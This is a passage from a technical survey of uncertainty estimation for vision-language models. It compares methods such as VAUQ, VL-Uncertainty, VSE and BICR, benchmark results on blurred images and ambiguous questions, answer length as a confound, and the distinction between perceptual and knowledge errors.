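$$s = H(\text{full image}) - \alpha\,\bigl[H(\text{masked image}) - H(\text{full image})\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is large when the image removed a lot of uncertainty, and subtracting it makes the answer look more reliable. The weight $\alpha$ scales this term. The method adds up the attention from the answer's tokens to each image patch in the middle and later layers, then masks the patches with the highest totals. In the published LLaVA examples, the masked patches make up 60% of the image.

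Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the mask covers the whole image. For the green banana, entropy is 0.056 with the image and 0.008 without it, so the score is 0.056 + 0.048 = 0.10. If the question is instead about the colour of a car, four colours are equally likely without the image, and the entropy is 1.39. With the image, one colour has probability 0.99 and the entropy is again 0.056, so the score is 0.056 − 1.33 = −1.27. Token entropy is the same for both answers, but VAUQ ranks the banana answer as much more doubtful.

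VAUQ's score can find answers that ignore the image, but it rates confident misreadings of the image as safe, a weakness that matters more for perceptual errors. For example, an electricity meter could show almost any number, so entropy is high without the image. If glare then makes the model confidently read 4817 as 4317, the image has greatly reduced the entropy, and VAUQ rates the answer among the safest.

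The results on ViLP show what each part of the score contributes.

| AUROC, LLaVA-1.5-7B / Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Images that fit expectations | Images that contradict them |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.83 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 0.45 |
| Entropy added by masking | 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.63 |
| Both combined (VAUQ) | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.60 |

The second row does poorly on ordinary images because many right answers there, such as that a banana is yellow, need little help from the image. The combination trades some of the gain on images that contradict expectations for better results on ordinary ones, so the best $\alpha$ depends on how common contradicting images are. They make up two thirds of ViLP, which is surely more than in most uses.

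Over four VLMs and four benchmarks, VAUQ has a mean AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for semantic entropy and 0.64 for perplexity, a score based on the probability of the answer's tokens. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VAUQ takes 0.73 seconds per question, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy. On a benchmark that marks the relevant region of each image, the AUROC with LLaVA depended on what was hidden: 0.79 for masking the marked region, 0.78 for masking the most attended patches, 0.75 for blanking the whole image and 0.73 for random masking.

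Some of the lead comes from tuning. Park and colleagues searched over $\alpha$ and the masked share, and at least some of the main results use the best setting for the benchmark being tested. Performance may drop only slightly without this per-benchmark tuning. With settings chosen on MM-Vet, AUROC on CVBench, a test of visual perception, was 0.72 instead of 0.73.

### Altering the image and the question together

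*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) blurs the image at five strengths and uses a small text model to rephrase the question five times, with more freedom each time. It pairs the blurred images with the rephrased questions from mildest to strongest, samples one answer per pair and computes the semantic entropy of the five answers. The idea is that a model that can answer the question correctly will give the same answer when the input changes slightly.

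An answer is flagged as wrong if the entropy exceeds 1. With five answers and natural logarithms, a split of three, one and one has an entropy of 0.95, and a split of two, two and one has 1.05. The rule therefore flags an answer only when fewer than three of the five agree.

The reported gain is in detection accuracy, the share of answers that the flag classifies correctly. Averaged over ten VLMs, the flag's accuracy is 71.8% on MM-Vet, compared with 65.3% for semantic entropy. The corresponding figures are 72.0% and 62.3% on LLaVA-Bench, 57.9% and 53.6% on MMMU, and 75.4% and 72.8% on ScienceQA.

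Detection accuracy at a fixed threshold can rise without any improvement in ranking. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers wrong and a method flags answers at random. Flagging 20 answers classifies 44% correctly on average, and flagging 80 classifies 56% correctly. Altering the input makes answers vary more and so produces more flags, which alone raises detection accuracy on hard benchmarks. The semantic entropy baseline also looks unreliable on MMMU, where four pairs of models each share an identical figure. Qwen2-VL-2B and InternVL2-1B, for example, both have 53.82%. Some of these values were probably copied by mistake.

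The method is also sensitive to its settings. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 218 questions of MM-Vet, where semantic entropy reaches 72.5%.

| What varies | Detection accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Image only / question only / both | 77.1 / 74.3 / 82.1 |
| Blur radius up to 0.5 / 1.0 / 1.4 / 2.5 | 75.7 / 74.3 / 82.1 / 76.2 |
| Rephrasing model with 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 / 7 billion parameters | 50.9 / 69.3 / 82.1 / 73.4 |

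In each row, the chosen setting scores much higher than the settings next to it. With a larger rephrasing model, the gain over semantic entropy shrinks from almost ten points to one. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happens because larger models add unnecessary details to the question, but it is at least as likely that the settings fit these 218 questions by chance.

Two later studies ran VL-Uncertainty as a baseline and scored it by AUROC. It beats semantic entropy in 10 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in Park and colleagues' study, but in only 3 of the 11 that allow a comparison in Huy and colleagues' study. Both studies were promoting a competing score, so neither is neutral, but neither found the consistent advantage reported in the original paper. Blur is also a visual problem in itself, and the next section covers further tests on blurred images.

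### Altering only the image

Huy and colleagues think the problem is the rephrasing. They paired several rephrasings of each ViLP question with several noisy versions of its image, collected an answer for every pair and grouped the answers by meaning. For each group, they computed the largest share of answers from a single rephrasing and the largest share from a single noisy image. If the wording of the question decides the answer, the first share will be higher.

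For all four models tested, answers depended more on how the question was worded than on which noisy image came with it, at 54% against 39% for Qwen2.5-VL and 37% against 35% for Gemma 3. This comparison is fair only if there are as many rephrasings as noisy images. It also doesn't show that wording matters more than images in general, because the noise was mild. In a separate test with an embedding model, which turns an image and question into one vector, rephrasing the question moved the vector almost five times as far as the noise did.

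Their own score, Visual Semantic Entropy (VSE), leaves the question alone. It makes ten copies of the image with slight random noise, samples one answer for each at temperature 1, and groups the answers by meaning. From each group it picks the most typical answer, and the score is

$$U = \sum_{k \ne k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'}),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, $p_k$ its typical answer and $d$ the distance in meaning between two answers. For the meter, with seven answers of 4817, two of 4317 and one of 4811, and a distance of 1 between any two readings, $U$ is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. That is the chance that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, disagree.

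Most of the improvement comes from the noise rather than the new formula. The table gives AUROC on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need common sense and general knowledge.

| | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy with noisy images | VSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Semantic entropy users could get most of this gain by adding a little noise to the image before each sample, without extra passes. On OK-VQA, the gain over plain semantic entropy is only about 0.01 for three of the four models.

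It is less clear that the noise reveals doubt about the image. Huy and colleagues tested this by adding noise either only to the objects mentioned in the question and answers or only to the rest of the picture. AUROC was 0.79 with noise on the objects and 0.75 with noise on the rest, compared with 0.71 for the same formula without noise. They conclude that the score reflects visual ambiguity, but about half of the gain remains when only the rest of the picture is noisy. Some of the gain may come from making the model less fixed on one answer, which noise in any part of the input might do.

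VSE has one advantage over VAUQ in finding misreadings. If a digit is close to the encoder's boundary between an 8 and a 3, slight noise may push it across in some copies of the image, and the samples will disagree. Noise can't restore a gap in the digit that glare has closed, so in the worst misreadings the samples would still all agree on the wrong answer.

The papers on VAUQ and VSE both report results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MM-Vet and ViLP, so those figures can be set side by side.

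| AUROC, Park and colleagues / Huy and colleagues | MM-Vet | ViLP |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.58 / – |
| The study's own score | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.64 / 0.65 |

The new scores agree closely, but the baselines on MM-Vet don't. Semantic entropy differs by 0.12 on the same 218 questions, enough to change whether it ranks above or below VL-Uncertainty. Sampling settings, grouping or marking must account for the gap. The size of each claimed gain therefore depends heavily on how well the older method was run. On ViLP, where the prior is strongest, both new scores stay at about 0.65 for this model, and VAUQ reaches that level without drawing any samples.

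### Training a probe on blanked images

BICR, short for Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking, uses the altered image only in training. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, run the VLM twice on each training question, once with the real image and once with a black one, and store the hidden state at the last token of the question. A probe then learns to predict from the real-image state whether the answer is right. An extra term in training applies to the questions that the model got right:

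$$\text{penalty} = \max\bigl(0,\ \gamma - (\hat p_{\text{real}} - \hat p_{\text{black}})\bigr),$$

where $\hat p$ is the probe's confidence and $\gamma$ a minimum gap. With a gap of 0.2, a confidence of 0.80 on the real image and 0.75 on the black one costs 0.15, while 0.80 and 0.55 cost nothing. At test time the probe sees only the real image, so it needs no second pass.

The experiment is harder than those in most probe studies because the probe trains on 20,000 questions from GQA alone, while the test has 30,514 questions from seven sources, six of them new to the probe. Averaged over five VLMs, BICR has an AUROC of 0.786 and an ECE of 0.071, compared with 0.766 and 0.093 for the same kind of probe without the extra terms, and 0.557 and 0.380 for P(True).

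The blank image therefore adds about 0.02 to AUROC. A second comparison in the paper, which removes only the penalty from BICR, gives a gain of 0.033. But without the penalty, BICR scores slightly below the plain probe (0.753 against 0.766), which suggests that its settings weren't retuned, so 0.02 is the safer estimate. On the harder medical, finance and college questions, the blank image improves calibration more clearly than ranking.

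The probe may not learn what its designers intend. It can satisfy the penalty by recognising the state that a black image produces, which never occurs in normal use, without learning to detect when the model has ignored a real photograph. In a test of this on questions where the VLM behaves as if the image didn't matter, BICR's confidence was more accurate than that of the seven baselines. None of those baselines alters the image, so the test doesn't show how BICR compares with VAUQ or VSE.

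BICR's target also conflicts slightly with its purpose. The probe should give less confidence to answers that ignore the image, but some of those answers are right, and lower confidence in right answers reduces its AUROC. Checking whether the model used the image would require a different test from checking whether its answer is correct.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that changing an image can leave a model's answer identical but shift its confidence so much that wrong answers get higher confidence than right ones. The finding covers token probabilities and probes, but the main tests left out sampling-based scores. VSE would measure no disagreement in such a case because it compares only the answers, whereas VAUQ and BICR use internal signals that can change even when the answer does not.

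## Blurred images, ambiguous questions and answer length

The tests in the previous section damaged good photographs on purpose. People also send VLMs photographs that are already blurred, or ask questions that the photograph can't answer. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty scores rise on such inputs, and whether this depends on the problem being in the image, the question or the match between them. The cause matters because a user can fix blur by taking a new photograph, but has to reword an ambiguous question.

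### Sorting photographs by what is wrong with them

The photographs come from VizWiz, a dataset of pictures that blind people took with their phones, each with a spoken question such as whether the milk has expired. Ten crowd workers answered each question. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) asked five workers to mark the reasons when the ten answers were not identical. They could choose more than one reason, including a poor image, an answer that isn't in the picture, an invalid, ambiguous or subjective question, and answers that differ only in wording.

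Wang and colleagues used these votes to form four groups:

| Group | Votes from the five workers | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | At most one for a poor image, and at most two for any reason related to the question | 150 |
| Image | At least four for a poor image, and at most two for any reason related to the question | 150 |
| Question | At most one for a poor image, at least three for an invalid or subjective question, and no unanimous vote for ambiguity or a missing answer | 150 |
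| Mismatch | All five for an ambiguous question, or all five for an answer that isn't in the picture | 122 |

The rules selected 6,730 candidates, and three annotators with research experience removed those with errors or an unclear cause. The mismatch group also had 150 items, but 28 were duplicates, which leaves 572 photographs with questions in total. In 113 of the 122 mismatch items, the unanimous vote was for ambiguity.

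The clean group is not entirely clean. Bhattacharya and colleagues collected reasons only for questions on which people's answers differed, so every clean item had some disagreement. Crowd workers for *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) could also answer "unanswerable", and in a separate sample of 300 items chosen with the clean rule, 21.4% of the answers were "unanswerable".

The question group also overlaps with the mismatch group. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that votes for an invalid question and for a missing answer very often occurred together, and the question group excludes a question for a missing answer only when all five workers marked one.

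### Detecting uncertain inputs instead of wrong answers

In the earlier sections, AUROC was the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Wang and colleagues instead measure the chance that an input from one of the three problem groups gets a higher score than a clean input, regardless of whether the model answered correctly.

A score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers can differ greatly from its AUROC for detecting blur. Suppose a model answers questions about 100 clean and 100 blurred photographs, and gets 80 of the clean ones and 40 of the blurred ones right. A score that is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one detects errors perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. In a random pair of one blurred and one clean photograph, the blurred one has the higher score 48% of the time and the scores tie 44% of the time, so the AUROC for detecting blur is 0.48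 + 0.22 = 0.70. A score that is 1 for every blurred photograph and 0 for every clean one detects blur perfectly, but its AUROC for detecting wrong answers is 0.71.

The values below therefore can't be compared with the correctness AUROCs of other studies, even for the same model. For example, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy reaches an AUROC of 0.85 at detecting poor images in this benchmark, while Huy and colleagues measured 0.72 at detecting wrong answers on MM-Vet.

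Studies that use damaged photographs can measure how well uncertainty detects wrong answers or how well it detects the damage itself. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) measures the detection of wrong answers under 19 image conditions. When the model grew from 2 to 7 billion parameters, the mean AUROC of its internal confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.98, while that of its stated confidence rose only from 0.61 to 0.69. In low light, the larger model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.56, close to guessing. These results show that a model's probabilities can identify its wrong answers on damaged photographs, but they don't show whether the probabilities can distinguish damaged photographs from undamaged ones.

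### Results by source

Nine VLMs answered the 572 questions, once with greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) and ten times at temperature 0.7. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial Google model whose token probabilities were not available. Word overlap measures how many words the ten samples share. DegMat averages how strongly the samples in each pair entail each other, and LUQ compares entailment with contradiction.

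| AUROC, image / question / mismatch | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 / 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.89 / 0.80 |
| Sequence probability | – | 0.84 / 0.88 / 0.82 |
| Word overlap | 0.82 / 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.85 / 0.87 / 0.76 |
| Mean token entropy | – | 0.81 / 0.81 / 0.78 |
| DegMat | 0.80 / 0.81 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.60 |
| P(True) | – | 0.27 / 0.26 / 0.43 |
| LUQ | 0.66 / 0.70 / 0.57 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.54 |

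Semantic entropy does well on both models, but sequence probability matches it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a single pass. Each group has 122 to 150 items, which gives 95% intervals of ±0.04 to ±0.07, so most of the differences between the top scores are too small to be reliable.

The sampling software also affects some scores. The Qwen2.5-VL-7B figures come from an earlier program than the one used for the other models. When Wang and colleagues reran Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same program as the others, semantic entropy's score changed by at most 0.02 in these three comparisons, but on mismatches LUQ rose from 0.54 to 0.70 and DegMat from 0.60 to 0.76.

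Mismatches were the hardest group to detect with semantic entropy for eight of the nine models, although for two of them the next-hardest group was within 0.015. A likely reason is that a model can still give a definite answer to an ambiguous question. If a photograph shows a trolley in a shop and the question is "What is this?", a model may answer "a shopping trolley" ten times, which gives a semantic entropy of 0. The human answers differ because ten people read the question in several ways, while one model may read it the same way every time. A model is more likely to make different guesses about a blurred label.

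An earlier version of the benchmark, which tested four mostly older models, found that poor images, rather than mismatch, were the hardest problem to detect.

Differences in wording could have distorted the mismatch results, since 84% of the mismatch items and none of the clean ones had at least three votes for synonymous answers. Wang and colleagues tested this with 300 other VizWiz items whose answers differed only in wording or level of detail. After they matched these items with clean ones on answerability and the other reasons for disagreement, the AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.51. Models therefore don't seem to become more uncertain just because people would word the answer differently.

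### Why P(True) ranks poor photographs as safer

An AUROC of 0.27 means that P(True) gave the poor photograph the lower uncertainty in about three quarters of the pairs. The prompt partly explains this. Wang and colleagues had not stored Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to the VizWiz questions, so they asked the model to judge truth from a prompt that contained the question but no answer. The probability of "True" therefore can't measure confidence in an answer, and there is no reason to expect it to fall when the photograph is blurred.

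The missing answer only partly explains the low scores, because Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight Google model, was given its own answer and still scored 0.29, 0.26 and 0.33. It refused to answer 71% of the questions with poor images. A reply such as "the image is too blurry to read" is true, so a model that judges it correctly will assign "True" a high probability. P(True) therefore ranks the blurred photograph among the safe ones.

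When Wang and colleagues added "Answer with a short phrase." to each question, refusals fell and Gemma's P(True) on poor images rose from 0.29 to 0.79, which supports this account. P(True) estimates whether the reply is right, and a refusal can be the right reply, so the score of 0.29 doesn't necessarily mean that P(True) failed at the task it was designed for.

### Image-aware scores against simpler baselines

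Wang and colleagues also ran five scores designed for VLMs. Three of them are VL-Uncertainty, which alters the image and the question together, VAUQ, which hides the part of the image that the answer relies on, and BICR, a probe trained with black images. The fourth, response SVAR, adds up the attention from the answer to the image and treats low attention as uncertainty. The fifth comes from a method called Dropout Decoding. It is the average word entropy at the image positions, which Huy and colleagues also used to measure visual confidence. (Dropout Decoding has a second component, which did worse than guessing on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.)

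Each of the first three has a baseline without its distinguishing component. All rows come from a separate run with answers of up to 128 tokens.

| AUROC, image / question / mismatch | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.61 / 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.55 / 0.57 |
| Baseline: semantic entropy on unaltered inputs | 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.55 / 0.56 |
| VAUQ | 0.80 / 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.71 |
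| Baseline: its entropy without masking | 0.78 / 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.70 / 0.67 |
| BICR | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.46 / 0.55 |
| Baseline: plain probe | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.47 | 0.55 / 0.43 / 0.53 |
| Response SVAR | 0.83 / 0.82 / 0.68 | 0.61 / 0.72 / 0.70 |
| Dropout Decoding score | 0.81 / 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.47 / 0.35 |
| Mean token entropy, for comparison | 0.79 / 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.67 |

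VL-Uncertainty does worse than its baseline on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about the same on LLaVA, though both methods use only five samples. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on poor-quality images, counting the words in the answer scores 0.75, well above either method.

VAUQ beats its baseline in all six comparisons, but by only 0.02 to 0.03. On Gemma 4 12B the gain on poor images is larger, from 0.79 to 0.87, but hiding randomly chosen parts of the image gives 0.85, so most of that gain doesn't depend on hiding the part the answer relies on.

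With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BICR has the best results in the table on poor images and poor questions, but it is close to chance on mismatches. With LLaVA, it is close to chance everywhere. The weak results may come from its training data. The probe was trained on 430 questions about computer-generated scenes, while the original study used 20,000 questions about photographs, so this is a harsh test of how well a probe transfers.

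VAUQ is the only image-aware score that beats mean token entropy in all six comparisons, and it does so by a small margin. Response SVAR and the Dropout Decoding score each beat mean token entropy in some columns for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but fall far behind it on poor images with LLaVA. These scores were designed to find wrong answers or reduce errors, so weak results at detecting blurred photographs don't refute the original claims about them.

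### Editing clean inputs

Comparing groups of different photographs does not show whether a score reacts to blur or to something else that blurred photographs have in common. Wang and colleagues therefore also edited clean inputs and compared each edited version with its original. They used 150 clean VizWiz items, 150 VQAv2 items and 600 questions about CLEVR scenes, which are computer-generated pictures of simple coloured objects with a complete record of what each picture contains.

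There are 15 kinds of edit:

- Seven change the image, for example with blur, noise, darkening or pixelation.
- Five change the question. A program adds typos, drops words or swaps phrases, and GPT-4o rewrites the question to be invalid or to ask for an opinion.
- Three create a mismatch. GPT-4o makes the question ambiguous or asks about something outside the frame, or the program darkens the region that the question refers to.

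The first of the two paired measures, the uncertainty reflection rate (URR), is the share of pairs in which the edited version has the higher uncertainty score. Ties do not count as increases. For example, if the score changes by 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 in five pairs, it rises in three of them, so URR is 0.6. Sampling the same clean input twice gives a URR of about 0.45 to 0.48 rather than 0.5, because ties are common, so a URR in that range indicates no effect. The table averages three sampling-based scores (word overlap, DegMat and LUQ).

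| URR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the image | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Blur | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Question rewritten to ask for an opinion | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Typos | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Question rewritten to be ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Scores rose mostly for damaged images and requests for an opinion. On the four models that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, the URR was clearly above the no-effect level in 112 of 168 image settings and 61 of 120 question settings, but in at most 14 of 40 mismatch settings. Harmless edits, such as a slight crop or changed punctuation, gave a URR of 0.49 to 0.52 with ties counted as half, so the scores don't rise with just any change.

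The URR for ambiguous rewrites may be low because the scores miss the ambiguity or because GPT-4o's rewrites are not ambiguous. Nobody measured how many of the rewrites have the intended effect. A control on CLEVR separates the two explanations. In a scene with a metal cube and a metal sphere, "What shape is the yellow metal object?" becomes "What shape is the metal object?", which has two right answers. For both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 4 12B, the URR was 0.28 higher with this edit than with one that keeps a single right answer.

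Sampling can therefore detect ambiguity when the competing answers are obvious. But for Gemini 3.1 Pro, part of the 0.22 rise in the score comes from replies that list all the matching objects. The model listed them in 79% of its samples on attribute questions, compared with 3% on clean questions. These replies handle the ambiguity well, so a rise in the score is of little use as a warning.

### Does uncertainty rise when an edit causes an error?

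The second paired measure, the hallucination consistency coefficient (HCC), asks whether the score rises more in pairs where the edit turns a right answer into a wrong one. It is an ordinary correlation between the change in score $\Delta U$ and a mark that is 1 for those pairs and 0 for the others:

$$\mathrm{HCC} = \frac{\overline{\Delta U}_1 - \overline{\Delta U}_0}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_0}{n^2}},$$

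where $\overline{\Delta U}_1$ and $\overline{\Delta U}_0$ are the mean changes in the two groups of pairs, $n_1$ and $n_0$ their sizes, $n$ the total and $s$ the standard deviation of all the changes. In the example with five pairs, suppose the edit caused errors in the first two. The mean change is 0.4 for them and 0 for the other three, $s$ is 0.24, and HCC is 0.81.

HCC requires known right answers, so Wang and colleagues computed it only on CLEVR. They checked the 600 questions against the scene records and removed 138 that had a wrong or ambiguous reference answer. They also left out the edits that can change the right answer, such as dropped words and GPT-4o's rewrites. Searching each answer for the reference string alone would have given Qwen2.5-VL-7B an accuracy of 12.7% on clean counting questions, compared with 98.7% from a program that also recognises number words. They did not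 check that program against human marks.

The edits caused many errors. For example, blur turned 49% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's counting answers from right to wrong. HCC was defined in 1,902 settings, each a combination of model, score, edit and question type. Its 95% interval was entirely above zero in only 693 of them (36%), meaning that uncertainty rose significantly more where the edit caused an error. The interval was entirely below zero in 115 settings.

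Chance alone would put about 48 intervals above zero, but that count still understates the signal a little, because 597 settings have fewer than ten pairs in which a right answer became wrong, too few to detect anything but a strong effect. The effect is small, though. Among pairs whose original answer was right, the change in score separates new errors from answers that stayed right with a median AUROC of 0.60.

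The score of the edited input alone does better, with a median AUROC of 0.69. Subtracting the original score probably removes useful information, because edits more easily cause errors on questions where the model was already uncertain, but the scores for those questions have less room to rise. Fazla and colleagues also found in their clinical test that a single score was more useful than its change. A deployed system normally receives only the damaged photograph, so 0.69 is also the more relevant figure in practice.

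The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash depends on an artefact. Hidden reasoning used part of the model's output limit, so many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Of the model's 969 changes from right to wrong, 775 involved a cut-off reply. Without these pairs, the median AUROC of the change in score falls from 0.66 to 0.50, which is chance level.

### Answer length as a confound

Simply counting the words in the answer separates poor images from clean ones better than semantic entropy does, with an AUROC of 0.87 versus 0.77 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.78 versus 0.67 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

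The cause is mostly refusals, which are usually full sentences about why the picture can't be read. Semantic entropy may even miss these cases. If ten samples all amount to "the image is too blurry", they score 0, which is lower than the score for a clean photograph on which the samples disagree.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length can also match complex detectors of wrong answers on text. In *U-Space* (2026), another text study, output length reached an AUROC of 0.69 at predicting errors, one point below a method that needs five passes. Its AUROC fell to 0.52 in a test that controlled for length.

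Wang and colleagues controlled for answer length in two ways. In the first, they compared only clean and problem inputs whose answers have the same number of words. In the second, they fitted the relation between length and score on clean inputs and subtracted it from the scores. They report the lower of the two AUROCs for the best of the four sampling-based scores. The table shows the results for poor images, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's figures from the rerun.

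| | Refusals, poor / clean images | Length alone | Semantic entropy | Best sampling score after length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 71% / 3% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% / 3% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% / 1% | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% / 2% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27% / 2% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8% / 1% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

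Where models rarely refuse, the scores lose little or nothing. On Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they add almost nothing to what length alone predicts. When Wang and colleagues added the score to a classifier that used only length, it improved by 0.01 on Gemma and got 0.01 worse on Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the figure of 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on how length is measured, and rises to 0.66 if one counts the words of the full answer instead of the first 20 tokens.

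Poor questions remain detectable after the control, with scores of 0.77 on Gemma 4 12B, 0.81 on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.78 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores for mismatches are 0.77, 0.65 and 0.62, respectively. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues set 0.60 as the value that scores on these three models must significantly exceed. For mismatches, only Gemma's score is significantly above 0.60.

Controlling for length also removes a useful signal, since refusing is one way a model expresses uncertainty. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, tested whether such refusals are justified. With the figures removed, OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 260 questions. When a second prompt explicitly allowed guessing, it answered 250 of them and got 25% right, compared with about 20% for random guessing, so the refusals were mostly warranted. Controlling for length shows what the sampling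 scores add for a system that already detects refusals.

The 20-token cap makes the control less reliable. Wang and colleagues scored only the first 20 tokens of every answer, which cut off 84% to 97% of answers from five of the open models. Among answers that reach the cap, the word count partly reflects how many tokens each word takes. A refusal in common words may fit more words into 20 tokens than a long product name does, so some of the length signal could come from vocabulary. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), a study of text models, did not run its length check on one dataset where more than 99% of a model's answers reached the limit.

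### Asking for a short answer

Wang and colleagues repeated the 572 questions on four models with "Answer with a short phrase." added at the end. Refusals on poor images fell from 27–71% of answers to 11–43%. On Gemma 4 12B, the best score for poor images rose by 0.11 to 0.88, which is now above the 0.82 for answer length alone. Placing the instruction before the question changed little.

The prompt therefore affects which method looks best. Wang and Nalisnick's *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* shows that a prompt can also easily increase refusals. Asking VLMs to abstain when uncertain made them much more reliable on unclear natural images, but not on galaxy classification, where they lacked the specialist knowledge. Refusals also complicate Seifi and colleagues' advice to choose a score by answer length, because a model shown a blurred photograph may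 give a sentence of refusal instead of a one-word answer, which changes the score that applies.

Short answers also lowered the best score for mismatches by 0.06 to 0.07 on all four models. A short phrase probably leaves the model no room to list several objects or ask which one the user means, so it names one of them, and the samples agree more often.

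## Errors of seeing and errors of knowledge

The tests in the last two sections altered the image or the question and mostly counted all wrong answers alike. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong answers by their likely cause and tested ten text uncertainty scores on the sorted answers. This is the most direct attempt so far to compare text methods on perceptual errors and knowledge errors.

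### One question through the decision tree

Vo and colleagues used two sets of questions that require a model to recognise what a photograph shows and then recall a fact about it. PopVQA covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The other set, from iNaturalist, has questions about plants and animals, such as the height range of a tree. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

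One question shows a moth and asks what area it is native to. A model answered the East Coast of North America, but the reference answer is Asia and Europe. Vo and colleagues look for the cause with four checks:

1. Does the model recognise the moth? They ask whether it is a Pale Tussock Moth, then repeat the question with the names of three other insects. The model has to say yes to the first name and no to the other three. If it fails, the label is "unknown entity".
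2. Did image damage cause the failure to recognise? This check concerns copies that the researchers damaged on purpose. They take photographs that passed the first check, add blur, noise, compression and lower resolution in four steps, and keep the first copy on which the model stops recognising the entity. The label is "visual-evidence failure".
3. Is the answer right? Here the model passed the recognition check but got the origin wrong.
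4. Does naming the entity fix the answer? They ask where the Pale Tussock Moth is native to, with the photograph still in the prompt. If the answer is now right, the model had the fact but didn't retrieve it from the picture ("unrecallable fact"). If it is still wrong, the label is "unknown fact".

Another example ends at the first check. Asked what country a palace complex is in, the model answers "In Beijing". The photograph shows the Mukden Palace in Shenyang, but when the researchers ask whether it is the Mukden Palace, the model answers no, it's the Forbidden City.

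The labels only roughly match the division into perceptual and knowledge errors. A model can see every mark on a moth's wing without knowing the species' name, so "unknown entity" is partly a gap in knowledge. A perceptual error can also be labeled a knowledge error. The three wrong names in the check come from the same broad group as the right one, so a model that knows only that it is looking at a moth could pass by rejecting a beetle, a grasshopper and a dragonfly. This may have happened in the moth example, because an American species, *Halysidota tessellaris*, is also called the pale tussock moth and lives in eastern North America. If the model mistook the moth for that species, it misidentified the animal but recalled a correct fact about the American species. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that an entity can pass the check even when the model represents it too coarsely to answer the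 question.

Knowledge errors are the most common type in these data. Unknown facts account for 51% to 64% of the iNaturalist questions, depending on the model, and about 37% of the PopVQA questions. Unknown entities account for 6% to 26% of the iNaturalist questions and 9% to 23% of the PopVQA questions. The best model answers only 21% of the iNaturalist questions and 35% of the PopVQA questions correctly.

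### Ten text scores close to chance

The ten scores include sequence probability, mean token entropy, semantic entropy, word overlap and DegMat, but not P(True) or stated confidence. For comparison, Vo and colleagues trained probes on hidden states computed before the model starts its answer. One uses the last image token inside the language model, and another uses the last eight tokens of the prompt. The table gives AUC-PR, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four models, as published.

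| | Entity recognised? | Answer right after recognition? | Damaged image or unknown entity? | Does naming the entity help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 74.5 | 29.6 | 31.4 | 49.8 |
| Sequence probability | 77.2 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 47.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 77.3 | 29.8 | 32.9 | 47.9 |
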